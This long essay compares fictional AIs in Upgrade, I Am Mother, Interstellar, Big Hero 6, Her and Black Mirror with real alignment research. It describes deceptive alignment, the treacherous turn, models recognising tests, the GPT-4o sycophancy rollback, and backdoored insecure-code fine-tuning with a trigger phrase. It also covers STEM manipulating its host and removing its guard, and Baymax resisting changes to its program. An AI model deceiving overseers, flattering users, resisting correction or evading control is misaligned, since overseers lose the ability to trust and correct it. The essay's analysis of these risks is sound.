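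*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) also draws on psychology, comparing current designs for AI memory with models of human memory from 1968 and 1972. It notes that most AI agents look up exact records and lack the human tendency to distort and reshape the past. The hosts are similar. The New England Skeptical Society observes that they can relive a memory so completely that they mistake it for the present. The *Generative Agents* experiment also drew comparisons with *Westworld*. However, Vice's *Google tells AI agents to behave like believable humans* attributes one of these to an outside observer, and PC Gamer's *The lead researcher behind those Sims-like 'generative agents'* traces the experiment's simulated town to the video game *The Sims*.

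Nolan may be describing his private conversations accurately. What researchers have published shows a borrowed name and a quotation, and no borrowed technique.

The park's trouble with memory has a counterpart in safety research. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) recommends that users be able to interpret an agent's memories and that agents be unable to edit them. It also argues that withholding memories from an agent may be easier than withholding other information, which would make memories useful for control. The park controls its hosts by withholding their memories, but its staff can't tell which ones a host has recovered.

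### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI released a real update with effects it hadn't planned. The update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

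The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the flattery worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that this happened generally.

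As in the park, the standard checks looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favorable results. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. Going back to the earlier version took about a day. The fault was much easier to fix than the park's because it was obvious to users and OpenAI could replace the whole model instead of looking for individual copies that had gone wrong.

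### Narrow training with broad effects

GPT-4o's flattery was related to the change that caused it. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a stranger effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied insecure code without disclosing the flaw. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI.

The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers sometimes included dangerous advice or the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The table shows how often different versions produced such misaligned answers to eight selected questions.

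| Training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original GPT-4o | 0% |
| Secure code | About 0% |
| Insecure code, with no explanation | 20% |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | About 0% |
| Insecure code only after a trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | About 50% |
| The same model, tested without the phrase | Under 0.1% |

The security class is the most informative comparison. The code was just as insecure, but the user wanted it, and the broad effect disappeared. This suggests that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and applied it elsewhere. The selected questions probably exaggerate the effect, since the rate was only about 6% on a larger set fixed in advance. Even the affected model usually gave normal answers.

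These results suggest that real models are harder to adjust precisely than the park's tablet implies. An engineer there can raise Teddy's aggression without changing his other scores, whereas training GPT-4o in one bad coding habit changed its answers on subjects unrelated to code. Diagnostic interviews can also miss problems, since an engineer who didn't know the other model's trigger phrase could have questioned it for hours and found almost nothing wrong.

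## Concealed plans in Upgrade and I Am Mother

A diagnostic interview is least useful against a machine with a *concealed plan*, a long-range aim that it hides behind helpful behavior until nobody can stop it. Ava hides a small one from Caleb in *Ex Machina*. In *Upgrade* (2018), written and directed by Leigh Whannell, and *I Am Mother* (2019), directed by Grant Sputore from a script by Michael Lloyd Green, the machine's plan is under way before the story starts. Both films reveal the steps out of order, which makes it hard to see how the plan worked.

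### How STEM gets a body

STEM is an AI on a chip that can control a person's movements, and it wants a human body of its own. Den of Geek's *Upgrade Ending Explained* concludes that STEM has been blackmailing its inventor, a young billionaire named Eron, for years while helping him build his company. At STEM's insistence, Eron hires men to paralyze Grey Trace, a mechanic who dislikes technology and has no implants. Grey's self-driving car crashes on the way home from Eron's house. The men then kill his wife, Asha, and shoot him in the neck, severing his spinal cord.

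Months later, after Grey has tried to kill himself, Eron offers him the chip. According to Birth.Movies.Death.'s *UPGRADE Insists On Taking Tech Seriously* (2018), STEM gives Eron the words that persuade Grey. From then on, STEM achieves most of its aims by giving Grey a reason to agree.

| What Grey agrees to | His reason | What STEM gains |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery to implant the chip | He will walk again | A connection to his body |
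| Pretending he is still paralyzed | Eron makes him sign an agreement | Few people who could warn him |
| Hunting the attackers | STEM identifies one from drone footage | A path to the witnesses it wants dead |
| Giving up control during a fight | The attacker is winning | Its first killing |
| Having a hacker remove the chip's input guard | Eron is trying to switch the chip off | Control without his permission |

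After the hack, STEM stops asking Grey for permission to control his body. When Grey wants to give up the hunt, STEM tells him that the ringleader, Fisk, will come after him anyway, and uses his body to drive to Fisk. It kills Fisk and then Eron, who could have built another STEM. Grey fights for control until his mind retreats into a dream in which Asha is alive. Hex Publishers quotes STEM's explanation, "All I needed was for his mind to break."

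Most of Grey's reasons were good at the time. He could walk again, and the first attacker was trying to kill him. But he didn't know that STEM had arranged his injury, and he would surely have refused the surgery if he had, so his consent is worth very little.

Each step also makes the next one harder to refuse. Birth.Movies.Death. compares STEM to an abusive friend who lets Grey enjoy feeling powerful and then leaves him to face what he has done. In one scene, Grey looks away while STEM uses his hands to torture a man to death, which makes it hard for him to go to the police afterward.

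Den of Geek points out two flaws in STEM's plan. STEM could have had Eron install it with full control from the start, and Eron could have broken the chip on the operating table. Perhaps STEM had less control over Eron than he later claims, since he tries to switch it off remotely.

### How Mother raises a better human

Mother's plan in I Am Mother takes decades. She is an AI that controls all the film's robots and becomes convinced that humanity will destroy itself unless someone reforms it. She kills nearly everyone but keeps 63,000 embryos in a bunker, where one of her robot bodies raises children and teaches them ethics. She kills the second child for failing an exam. The third, called Daughter, grows up believing that contamination has made the outside world deadly.

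Meanwhile, Mother's other robots hunt survivors and prepare the land for new people. In *'I Am Mother' Director Grant Sputore on Creating That Amazing Robot*, Pearson (2019) quotes Sputore as saying that the idea of Mother restarting the planet came in during rewrites. Earlier drafts put the characters in a *Mad Max*-like desert or an overgrown city.

When Daughter is in her late teens, a wounded woman reaches the airlock, and Daughter lets her in. Daughter passes her own exam, discovers what happened to the child before her, and escapes with the woman, who has promised her a community of survivors that doesn't exist. Daughter returns for her newborn brother and persuades Mother to let her raise him and the other embryos. She then shoots the robot that brought her up, which is one of Mother's many bodies.

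Afterward, Mother finds the woman and tells her that she lived only because she was useful. This suggests that the woman's arrival was Daughter's real exam. If so, it is odd that Mother earlier dug a finger into the woman's wound to learn where other survivors were. In *Interview with Director Grant Sputore and Stars Clara Rugaard and Hilary Swank*, Reed (2019) suspected from the actresses' resemblance that the woman and Daughter were related, but Sputore wouldn't give away the answer.

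### Treacherous turns and deceptive alignment

In Bostrom's *treacherous turn*, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts reshaping the world to suit its final goal. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on LessWrong, explains that a weak agent gains by trading with others and by seeming friendly to operators who could shut it down, whereas a strong one can take what it wants and resist its operators.

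An AI can also turn without having deceived anyone at first. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It does this by earning money and giving good answers until it becomes clever enough to realize that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

*Deceptive alignment* is a later and narrower idea about training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers a trained system that has become a planner with a different goal from the one that training rewards. The system is deceptively aligned if it knows enough about the rewarded goal to seem better suited to that goal than it is. Training changes systems that score badly, so a planner trying to keep its own goal has a reason to score well.

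Both ideas differ from ordinary lying. A person can lie on impulse, with no further plan, and an AI can carry out a long deception while saying little that is false. Much of what STEM tells Grey about his attackers, for example, is true.

An AI that starts out friendly but whose goal later drifts is another case, because its early good behavior was sincere. In a deliberate treacherous turn, the AI has the same goal all along and only its power changes, so anyone who relied on its early record was mistaken from the start.

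STEM's behavior fits the treacherous turn closely, because it asks for permission while it needs it and stops once the guard is gone. Mother fits less well, because she could overpower Daughter at any time and deceives her to control her upbringing. If Mother took a treacherous turn, it was against the rest of humanity, and the film doesn't show whether she had pretended to be friendly first.

Deceptive alignment is a more natural worry about Daughter. Sputore said in Bloody Disgusting's *‘I Am Mother’ Robot is Almost Entirely Practical, Director Grant Sputore Reveals* that early in the film he shows a robot teaching a girl to ask how educating a child differs from programming a machine. In that comparison, Mother is the developer and Daughter is the system in training. A child who knew that failing meant death would give whatever answers Mother wanted. Daughter learns this only after she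 passes, so her answers are better evidence of her values than if she had known.

### What good behavior can prove

"Have I ever done you harm?" Mother asks Daughter, in dialogue that TruStory FM reproduces. Daughter would have to answer no, but that shouldn't reassure her. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that Mother has a hidden plan, which is odds of 1 to 9. New evidence changes the odds like this:

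odds after = odds before × P(evidence | plan) ÷ P(evidence | no plan)

A Mother who is secretly trying to produce a perfect human would feed and teach Daughter just as well as one who isn't. Her kindness is equally likely in both cases, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 no matter how many kind acts Daughter counts.

Suppose instead that Daughter catches Mother in a lie, and that the chance of this is 0.5 if Mother has a plan and 0.05 if she doesn't. The odds that she has a plan become 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%. The table adds two variations, again with invented numbers.

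| Evidence | Probability if there is a plan | Probability if there is none | Belief in a plan (10% at first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help, in any amount | The same | The same | 10% |
| One lie | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% |
| One lie of a kind that protective parents also tell | 0.5 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 300 days without a slip, if a plotter slips on 1% of days | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5% |

A long clean record is therefore strong evidence against a careless plotter, but Bostrom describes a careful one. The philosopher John Danaher objected on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), that if an AI could hide its intentions indefinitely, no amount of testing could rule out a treacherous turn, and a dangerous AI might already exist. He expected Bostrom to say that plenty of good evidence should make the danger much less likely, but didn't find that qualification in the chapter.

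Danaher (2015), in *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters*, developed the objection by comparing Bostrom's argument to that of skeptical theists, who say that seemingly pointless suffering is no evidence against a good God because people can't expect to understand God's reasons. According to Danaher's summary for IEET, both arguments have significant "epistemic costs", meaning that they undermine what people can claim to know.

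Danaher is right that a perfect plotter would make good behavior worthless as evidence. But the calculation also limits Bostrom's argument, because help that leaves the probability of a hidden plan at 10% doesn't raise it either. Anyone who thinks such a plan is likely needs some other reason. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lacks the evidence needed to support its title.

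*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found that AI models can often recognize a test, with mixed results on whether recognizing it changes how they act.

### The clues Grey and Daughter had

Grey has several reasons to be suspicious:

- His car failed just after he visited Eron, who later turned up with a cure.
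- He has a vision of Asha alive in his hospital room, which Hex Publishers takes for a test run of the final dream.
- STEM kills a man who is no longer a threat.
- STEM makes a self-driving car crash into a detective who is following them, so it could have crashed Grey's car too.
- Fisk tells him that the job was only to paralyze him so that he could receive an implant.

The last two clues are the strongest, but they come after the hacker has removed the guard. Fisk's account and the messages on his phone also point to Eron. Grey would have found the same messages whether Eron was in charge or taking orders from STEM, so he can't use them to determine which was true.

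Birth.Movies.Death. argues that the plan would have failed if Grey had taken technology seriously instead of sneering at it, since he never grasps how much STEM understands and never seeks help. Asking for help earlier might well have saved him, but knowing more about technology might not have, because Eron designed STEM and was still worse off than Grey for years.

Daughter does better because she looks for evidence that Mother hasn't supplied. The arrival of a living woman is already hard to reconcile with what Mother told her. The woman says that robots shot her, and Daughter finds that the bullet didn't come from the woman's own gun. Daughter then learns about the earlier children. Viewers get another clue from the on-screen count of days since the extinction, which is far too high for Daughter's age. Travis (2019), in *The Artistic Pro-Life Theme in Netflix’s I Am Mother*, advises viewers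 to pause and do the arithmetic.

Daughter catches Mother in a lie, but the woman lies to her too. Daughter follows the woman across a wasteland before learning that she made up the other survivors.

### Whether Mother has the wrong goal

Mother shows no malice toward humanity as a whole. Sputore told Reed that he intended her as a response to films about robots that want to kill people, and described her as a robot that "loves humanity". In Francisco's *'I Am Mother' Editor Explains Ending*, the film's editor, Sean Lahiff, defends her intentions as being for humankind's good as she saw it.

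Lahiff points to a classroom scene that sets up Mother's outlook. Mother asks whether a doctor should let one patient die of a curable condition so that his organs can save five others. Travis, who teaches philosophy, says Mother follows Jeremy Bentham, who held that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering overall. Daughter leans toward Immanuel Kant, who held that people have a worth nobody may trade away. In the lesson, though, the roles look reversed. Daughter wants to know whether the five patients are good people, and Mother asks her whether every human has intrinsic value. That question is consistent with Mother believing in such value, but also with her having killed a child for failing an exam.

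The film doesn't reveal what Mother's makers told her to do, so it is unclear whether her goal is misspecified. If they asked her to preserve humankind, they failed to specify that this included the people already alive, much as Stark did with Ultron. If they gave her Bentham's principle and meant it, or if she arrived at her aim by herself, the objective is complete by its own standard, but the people she killed would have wanted a different one.

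Even Bentham's principle supports Mother only if her forecast is right. The doctor gives up one life for five. If seven billion people were alive before the extinction, Mother gave up about 111,000 lives for every embryo. That could reduce suffering overall only if humanity was about to destroy itself, or if many generations of her better humans will follow. As with the people Samaritan killed, nobody can now check whether humanity would have destroyed itself. An AI with a good objective could make the same mistake if it was too sure of a prediction.

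Mother hands over the embryos, which suggests she cares more about the result than about being in charge. But she still controls every other robot and could take the bunker back whenever Daughter disappointed her.

### Where the film-makers got their ideas

In Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Leigh Whannell Talks UPGRADE, Cronenberg Movies & Making Perfect Audience Moments* (2018), Whannell says he first imagined a quadriplegic controlled by a computer and worked backward from there, asking, "What does the computer want?" He started his research only after that. He told Dent, in *Leigh Whannell on Upgrade*, that he read Ray Kurzweil and other futurists on the merging of people and machines, and that he was less worried about AI than about how much of themselves people give to technology.

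This documented link to Kurzweil concerns the merger, not the hidden plan. STEM's plan resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but that link is not documented. Whannell wrote his first draft at least six years before he made the film in 2017, so the draft probably predates *Superintelligence*.

Sputore and Green came closer to the alignment problem. They told Fandango that they were thinking about whether they were ready to be parents and about the emergence of AI, and combined the two by imagining a child with a machine for a parent. Green also credits the James Cameron and Ridley Scott films they grew up with. In Wixson's *Sundance 2019 Interview*, Sputore asks what values people should instill in a machine that makes its own decisions. He told Lines, in *Interview with I AM MOTHER Director Grant Sputore*, that AI could become "orders of magnitude smarter than humans", leaving people like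 dogs trying to imagine a mobile phone.

In these interviews, Sputore and Green show an interest in the questions that alignment researchers ask, but they name no researcher or book. The interviews also date from 2019, when the script was at least three years old, so they may partly reflect what Sputore had heard about AI after it was written. He can't have taken anything from the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment, which came out in June, the month Netflix released the film.

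## Helpful machines in Interstellar, Big Hero 6 and Her

Jonathan Nolan wanted viewers of *Interstellar* (2014) to wrongly suspect its robots of hiding a plan. When he began writing the film in 2006, the treacherous ship's computer had been a cliché since HAL. He told Semafor that viewers are "waiting for it to go bad", but his robots turn out to be "loyal, brave, consistent, smart". The robot nurse in *Big Hero 6* (2014) and the talking operating system in *Her* (2013) also mean well, though a well-meaning companion can still mislead people, refuse an order or leave.

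### What 90% honesty could mean

In *Interstellar*, a pilot named Cooper searches for a new home for humanity with a crew that includes TARS, a former military robot shaped like a metal slab. Director Christopher Nolan explains in the Associated Press's *Q&A* (2014) that the robots' designers gave them a sense of humor and "variable levels of honesty" to put people at ease on long trips. Cooper changes these settings by voice. In dialogue quoted on Movie Mistakes, he sets humor to 75%, TARS starts a mock self-destruct countdown, and Cooper lowers the setting again.

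In *Interstellar*, the robot TARS has its honesty set at 90%, which alarms Cooper. TARS replies that absolute honesty isn't always the most diplomatic or the safest way to talk to emotional beings. Nobody in the film explains what the number measures, so it's unclear whether TARS would tell Cooper the truth if he asked whether the ship had enough fuel to get home and it didn't.

| What 90% could mean | TARS's likely answer | Is it safe? |
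|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of his statements are false | "No", nine times out of ten | No, because the crew can't tell which statements are false |
| He may lie a tenth of the time and chooses when | "Yes", if he thinks the truth would cause panic | No, because he may lie about whatever matters most |
| He tells the truth but softens it | "No, but we have some options" | Yes, if the "no" stays clear |
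| He says nothing false but holds some things back | "I'd rather not discuss fuel" | Only if he never holds back a danger |

If TARS lied at random 10% of the time, a ten-item docking checklist would be entirely true only 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 95% honesty, the setting Cooper chooses near the end, that rises to 60%. The crew could protect themselves by also asking CASE, the ship's other robot. If both robots lie randomly and independently 10% of the time, a yes-or-no answer they agree on is true about 99% of the time. This doesn't work if the robots choose their lies, because both may have the same reason to tell the same lie.

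TARS's explanation suggests that he chooses when to be dishonest, since he mentions the listener's emotions. Professor Brand, who runs the mission from Earth, is a human example of where that can lead. For decades he pretends that he can solve the equation needed to evacuate everyone, because he thinks people won't work to save the species if they know they will die themselves. Nearly everything else he tells them could be true, so he might score well above 90% for honesty.

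Keeping a secret without lying is harder than it looks. Cooper asks TARS whether Brand's daughter, Amelia, was close to another astronaut, and TARS says he wouldn't know. When Cooper asks whether that answer belongs to the 90% or the 10%, TARS mentions that he also has a discretion setting. Refusing to answer might have given Amelia away, since Cooper would wonder what TARS was hiding. To protect such secrets honestly, TARS would have to refuse all questions of this kind, even when there was nothing to hide.

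TARS also offers to switch on a light when he is joking, according to Fandom. A false statement deceives nobody if everyone knows it is a joke, so humor can be quite safe at any setting. The light couldn't make lies safe, because a lie only works if the listener doesn't know it is one. The safest design would keep factual honesty at 100% and let the user adjust only the jokes and the tact. Even then, Cooper would need a way to check the setting without asking TARS.

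The robots in *Interstellar* are more honest than the people. TV Tropes points to a scene where CASE receives a message that could hinder the mission and plays it to the crew in full, and compares the scene to *2001*.

TARS also drops into a black hole to collect the data needed to solve Brand's equation. The film's director, Nolan's brother Christopher, told the Associated Press that a robot can't have a survival instinct. Omohundro's chess robot has no such instinct, but it resists shutdown because being switched off would keep it from achieving its goal. A robot whose goal was the mission would accept its own destruction if that helped the mission. TARS's sacrifice is therefore compatible with instrumental convergence, and it doesn't show that he would let the crew switch him off if they wanted to abandon the mission.

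Nolan said he wanted to reply to *2001*. That isn't evidence that he drew on alignment research for TARS, and he started the script two years before Omohundro's Memphis talk.

### Personality settings in real machines

The settings scene influenced an experiment by Alex Wuqi Zhang, a doctoral student who found it jarring to see someone adjust a robot with such a strong social presence. He built a robot butler and had visitors to a mock living room hand it their bags, chat with it and ask for snacks. Some could program its behavior in detail, some had simple sliders and buttons, and some had no controls. The University of Chicago reports that those with detailed control saw the robot less as a social being and more as a preprogrammed tool. Zhang treats this as a drawback for products that rely on social appeal, but it could be an advantage for a companion that people might come to depend on.

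Language models now have something closer to TARS's dial. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors*, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Someone describes a trait in ordinary words, such as flattery. An automated process then collects the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while writing) when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

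v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To adjust the trait, engineers add a multiple of the vector while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + α × v

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it, without retraining. Engineers can also watch how strongly the activations point along v, which may warn them that a trait is growing.

Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, averaging (5, 2) when it flatters and (1, 1) when it doesn't. The vector is the difference, (4, 1). Setting α to −0.5 moves a flattering state from (5, 2) to (3, 1.5). The model won't necessarily flatter people half as often, and the change also lowers the second number, which the model may use for something else. Engineers have to test what each setting does, just as Cooper would have to find out what 90% means.

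The textbook suggests that negative steering might correct unwanted changes from fine-tuning, such as the broad shift that training on insecure code caused in GPT-4o. It also describes work that combined ten vectors, two for each of the five main dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. This setup is fairly similar to the robots' control panel in *Interstellar*.

### Baymax and the chip he won't give up

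The personality of Baymax, the inflatable nurse in Disney's *Big Hero 6*, is stored on a removable chip. Tadashi, a robotics student, wrote the care program on it and designed Baymax to stay active until the patient says, "I am satisfied with my care." After Tadashi dies in a fire, his 14-year-old brother, Hiro, adds a second chip with fighting moves so that Baymax can help catch a masked man connected with the fire. Baymax goes along because Hiro says it will improve Hiro's emotional state. With both chips in place, Baymax can fight but won't kill.

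The masked man is Callaghan, the professor whom Tadashi died trying to rescue. Hiro pulls out the care chip and orders Baymax to destroy Callaghan. Baymax attacks immediately and throws Hiro's friends aside, until one of them, Honey Lemon, puts the chip back. Baymax then apologizes for any distress he may have caused. His strength and skills stayed the same throughout, and only his aims changed.

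When Hiro tries to remove the chip again, Baymax keeps the port closed. He asks whether killing Callaghan would make Hiro feel better and whether it is what Tadashi wanted. Then he plays recordings of Tadashi testing him, and Hiro gives up.

Baymax's refusal to open his access port probably prevents a murder. Hiro is grieving and furious, and he has just shown that he would use an unrestricted Baymax to kill. He is also Baymax's patient, and helping him do so would be terrible care. The port would also stay closed to a thief who stole a Baymax to use as a weapon.

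When Hiro tries to remove Baymax's care program, Baymax uses that same program to decide whether to let him. If Tadashi had made a serious mistake in the program, such as a wrong drug dose, Baymax might have refused the repair just as calmly, as Omohundro's chess robot would. Honey Lemon could restore the care chip only because the fighting version of Baymax left his port unguarded. If he had guarded it then, as he does later, Callaghan would probably have died.

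Whether Baymax should refuse changes to its care program depends on whether its owner is more likely to misuse it than its designers are to have made a serious error. Imagine 10,000 Baymaxes, with 1% of owners who would misuse theirs if it accepted any change. That makes 100 dangerous robots. If the robots refuse all changes, and there is a 5% chance of a serious error in the program they share, then there is a 5% chance that all 10,000 are dangerous and a 95% chance that none are, which averages to 500. At this invented rate of misuse, refusing is the better policy only if the chance of an error is below 1%.

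A better design would let Baymax refuse to hurt anyone but not block every repair. For example, he could require a second person's approval before anyone removed the chip, and accept being switched off while waiting for it.

Baymax's existing off switch is a poor one. He deactivates when a patient says "I am satisfied with my care", but an unconscious patient can't say this, and a bystander has no equivalent. The sentence also works whether or not the patient is well. Near the end of the film, Baymax can save Hiro only by staying behind, and he waits until Hiro, in tears, says he is satisfied.

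*Big Hero 6* has a documented link to robotics, though not to alignment. Spice (2014), in *Carnegie Mellon's Inflatable Robotic Arm Inspires Design of Disney's Latest Character*, describes how co-director Don Hall saw an arm made of balloons at Carnegie Mellon and decided that Baymax would be inflatable too. Siddharth Sanan had built the arm for his doctorate, in a project on helping elderly and disabled people. It could rub a washcloth against his body and bring a spoon to his mouth. Hall told IEEE Spectrum that Baymax's "character, personality, and design" all came from that trip. DARPA (2014), the US military's research agency, notes that it supported the university's work on soft robots.

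Soft materials make a robot less likely to injure someone by accident, but they offer much less protection when the robot is trying to injure someone, as when Baymax attacks Callaghan in *Big Hero 6*.

### Samantha's departure

*Her*, written and directed by Spike Jonze, has no villain or weapon. Theodore, a lonely man in the middle of a divorce, buys an operating system that calls itself Samantha. She sorts his email, encourages his writing and becomes his girlfriend. When she briefly goes offline for an update, he runs through the city in a panic. He then learns that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterward, all the operating systems leave together for somewhere humans can't follow.

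Samantha resembles an awakened mind, but nobody tries to confine her and nobody is injured in an escape. She doesn't manipulate Theodore in order to leave, as Ava manipulates Caleb. Theodore still depends on her, and his dependence would be just as real if she felt nothing.

The alignment question is what an AI companion should aim for. Samantha fails if it should do what the user wants, because Theodore wants her to stay and to love only him, but she may have succeeded if it should do what is good for him in the long run. After she leaves, he writes a generous letter to his former wife and sits on a roof with a human friend. He might have been better off if she had encouraged more contact with other people earlier. A company that scored companions by how much time users spent with them would reward them for discouraging that contact.

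Samantha's makers could have prevented her departure with a capability limit that stopped her from learning beyond some point, and Theodore would have kept his companion. But if she is conscious, they would have been confining her for his comfort, much as Finch confined the Machine for everyone's safety.

Jonze said he got the idea for *Her* from an online chat program he had tried about ten years earlier. This gives the film a documented link to AI, but not to the risk debate. Its resemblance to later AI products is partly intentional on the developers' part. On May 13, 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a single word, "her". Many listeners thought one of the voices, Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who plays Samantha in the film.

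Johansson said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew Sky, but said that the voice belonged to another actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson, and that it had never intended an imitation. The post is good evidence that Altman wanted people to think of the film, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Johansson's voice, since the company could have hired the other actress first and noticed a useful resemblance later.

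### How many people have AI companions

A third of young people have used AI as a companion, according to a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked it for advice. Young Life, a Christian youth organization, surveyed young people in 11 other countries and found that more than a third had an AI companion. Most of those found it easier to confide in the companion than in some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

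Few of Gallup's respondents seem to be in Theodore's position. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Nearly half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but Gallup's researchers warn that the survey can't show why. Loneliness may lead people to AI, AI may make them lonelier, or something else may cause both.

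An experiment can separate these explanations better than a survey. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, spent more time socializing and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they started using AI again.

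About 84% of the participants said they used AI most often for productivity, which is also how Theodore first uses Samantha in *Her*, when she sorts his email. Some said that without AI, they had asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to it. The participants knew which group they were in, so some may have made a special effort to see friends or reported what they thought the researchers expected. But the result suggests that an assistant could leave people more isolated without ever acting as a companion, because they would ask each other for help less often.

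## Copied minds and hunting machines in Black Mirror

The British series *Black Mirror*, created by Charlie Brooker, tells a separate story in nearly every episode. It began on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix. Several of its best-known episodes are about a *digital copy*, a program that reproduces a particular person's mind or manner. In one, which aired ten months before *Her* opened, a grieving woman is given a program that talks like her dead boyfriend. Samantha in *Her*, by contrast, doesn't replace anyone. Two other episodes are about small machines that hunt people.

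A copy of a person can act like the original, have feelings, or be the same person as the original, and one of these may be true without the others. A good impressionist acts like someone else without becoming them. If a company copied a woman's whole mind while she was at work, the copy might be conscious, but she would still be at her desk, so there would be two people.

| Episode | What the copy comes from | Acts like the person? | Feels anything? | Same person? |
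|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be Right Back" (2013) | Messages, posts and videos | Partly | Left open | No |
| "White Christmas" (2014) | A chip that records a brain | Yes | The story assumes so | No, the original lives on |
| "San Junipero" (2016) | A mind uploaded at death | Yes | The story assumes so | Open to argument |
| "USS Callister" (2017) | DNA | Yes | The story assumes so | No, the original lives on |

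### A boyfriend rebuilt from his messages

In "Be Right Back", Martha's boyfriend Ash dies in a car accident. A friend signs her up for a service that imitates him using what he wrote online. Martha types to it, then uploads videos so it can speak to her on the phone, and finally orders a synthetic body. The android looks like Ash, but it doesn't sleep and it has none of his faults. When she tells it to leave the house one night, it goes, which annoys her because Ash would have argued.

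Online messages are a small sample of a person. If Ash sent fifty ten-word messages a day for ten years, the service had about 1.8 million words to work with. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day says about 58 million in that time, so the messages equal about 3% of that. Ash also chose what to write down for other people, which may be why the copy lacks his faults, and more messages of the same kind wouldn't restore them.

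Martha eventually takes the android to a cliff and tells it to jump. It prepares to obey, but begs for its life when she complains that Ash would never have done that. The begging is weak evidence of fear because it starts just after she points out how the android differs from Ash, though the android could still be afraid. Martha keeps it in her attic for years, with no way to find out whether she is storing an object or imprisoning someone.

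Brooker got the idea from his phone, when deleting a dead acquaintance's number felt disrespectful to him. While up at night with a new baby, he also wondered whether the people he read on Twitter might be dead and software might be writing their posts. He had read about ELIZA, a 1960s chat program whose creator's secretary was soon having a personal conversation with it. His reading about ELIZA is a documented link to the history of AI, but not to the risk debate.

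### Griefbots and Replika

Eugenia Kuyda, co-founder of the startup Luka, built a chatbot from the messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015. She had watched the episode "Be Right Back" after his death and wondered whether such a program would help people let go or be like keeping "a dead person in your attic". She released the chatbot in May 2016. Most people responded well, but it disturbed four of her friends, and one thought she had failed to learn the episode's lesson.

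Kuyda then founded Replika, a companion app released in November 2017 and partly inspired by "Be Right Back." But Replika builds its companion from the user's answers to questions, so it doesn't have to imitate anyone, dead or alive.

Large companies also worked on similar technology. Microsoft received a US patent in December 2020 for making a chatbot of a specific person from messages, posts, images and voice recordings, though one of its managers said there were no plans to build it. In June 2022 Amazon demonstrated a planned feature that would let its assistant Alexa copy a voice from about a minute of audio. In the demonstration, Alexa read a story to a child in a grandmother's voice. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies, compared the feature to the episode. He said he could see the temptation but worried that the person whose voice Alexa copied might never have consented.

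Researchers call a program that imitates a dead person a *griefbot*. Recent studies of users find that griefbots can help people understand their relationship with the person they lost, depending on their personal and social circumstances. Defenders compare griefbots to old home videos, but unlike a video, a griefbot attributes new sentences to a person who can't object.

A griefbot that only acts like the dead person can still cause trouble if a company charges for access. Brooker considered a scene in which Martha runs out of credit and has to top up her account before she can keep talking to Ash, and he thinks the crew may have filmed it.

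### Greta's assistant and Joe's confession

"White Christmas" moves from imitating a person to copying a whole mind. A surgeon implants a blank chip in a woman named Greta, leaves it to record her brain, and then removes it. The chip goes into a white, egg-shaped device called a cookie, where the copy is supposed to run Greta's house and make her toast exactly as she likes it. The copy wakes up believing that she is Greta and refuses to work. Matt, who trains cookies for a living, makes six months pass for her in a few seconds, with nothing to do, after which she gives in and makes the toast.

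Matt tells this story to a man named Joe in a remote cabin where the two seem to have spent five years. Joe eventually confesses to killing his former fiancée's father and leaving her young daughter alone, after which the girl froze to death. The cabin turns out to be inside a cookie, and this Joe is a copy. The police will use his confession against the real Joe. An officer then sets the copy to experience 1,000 years a minute and leaves it with a Christmas song on repeat.

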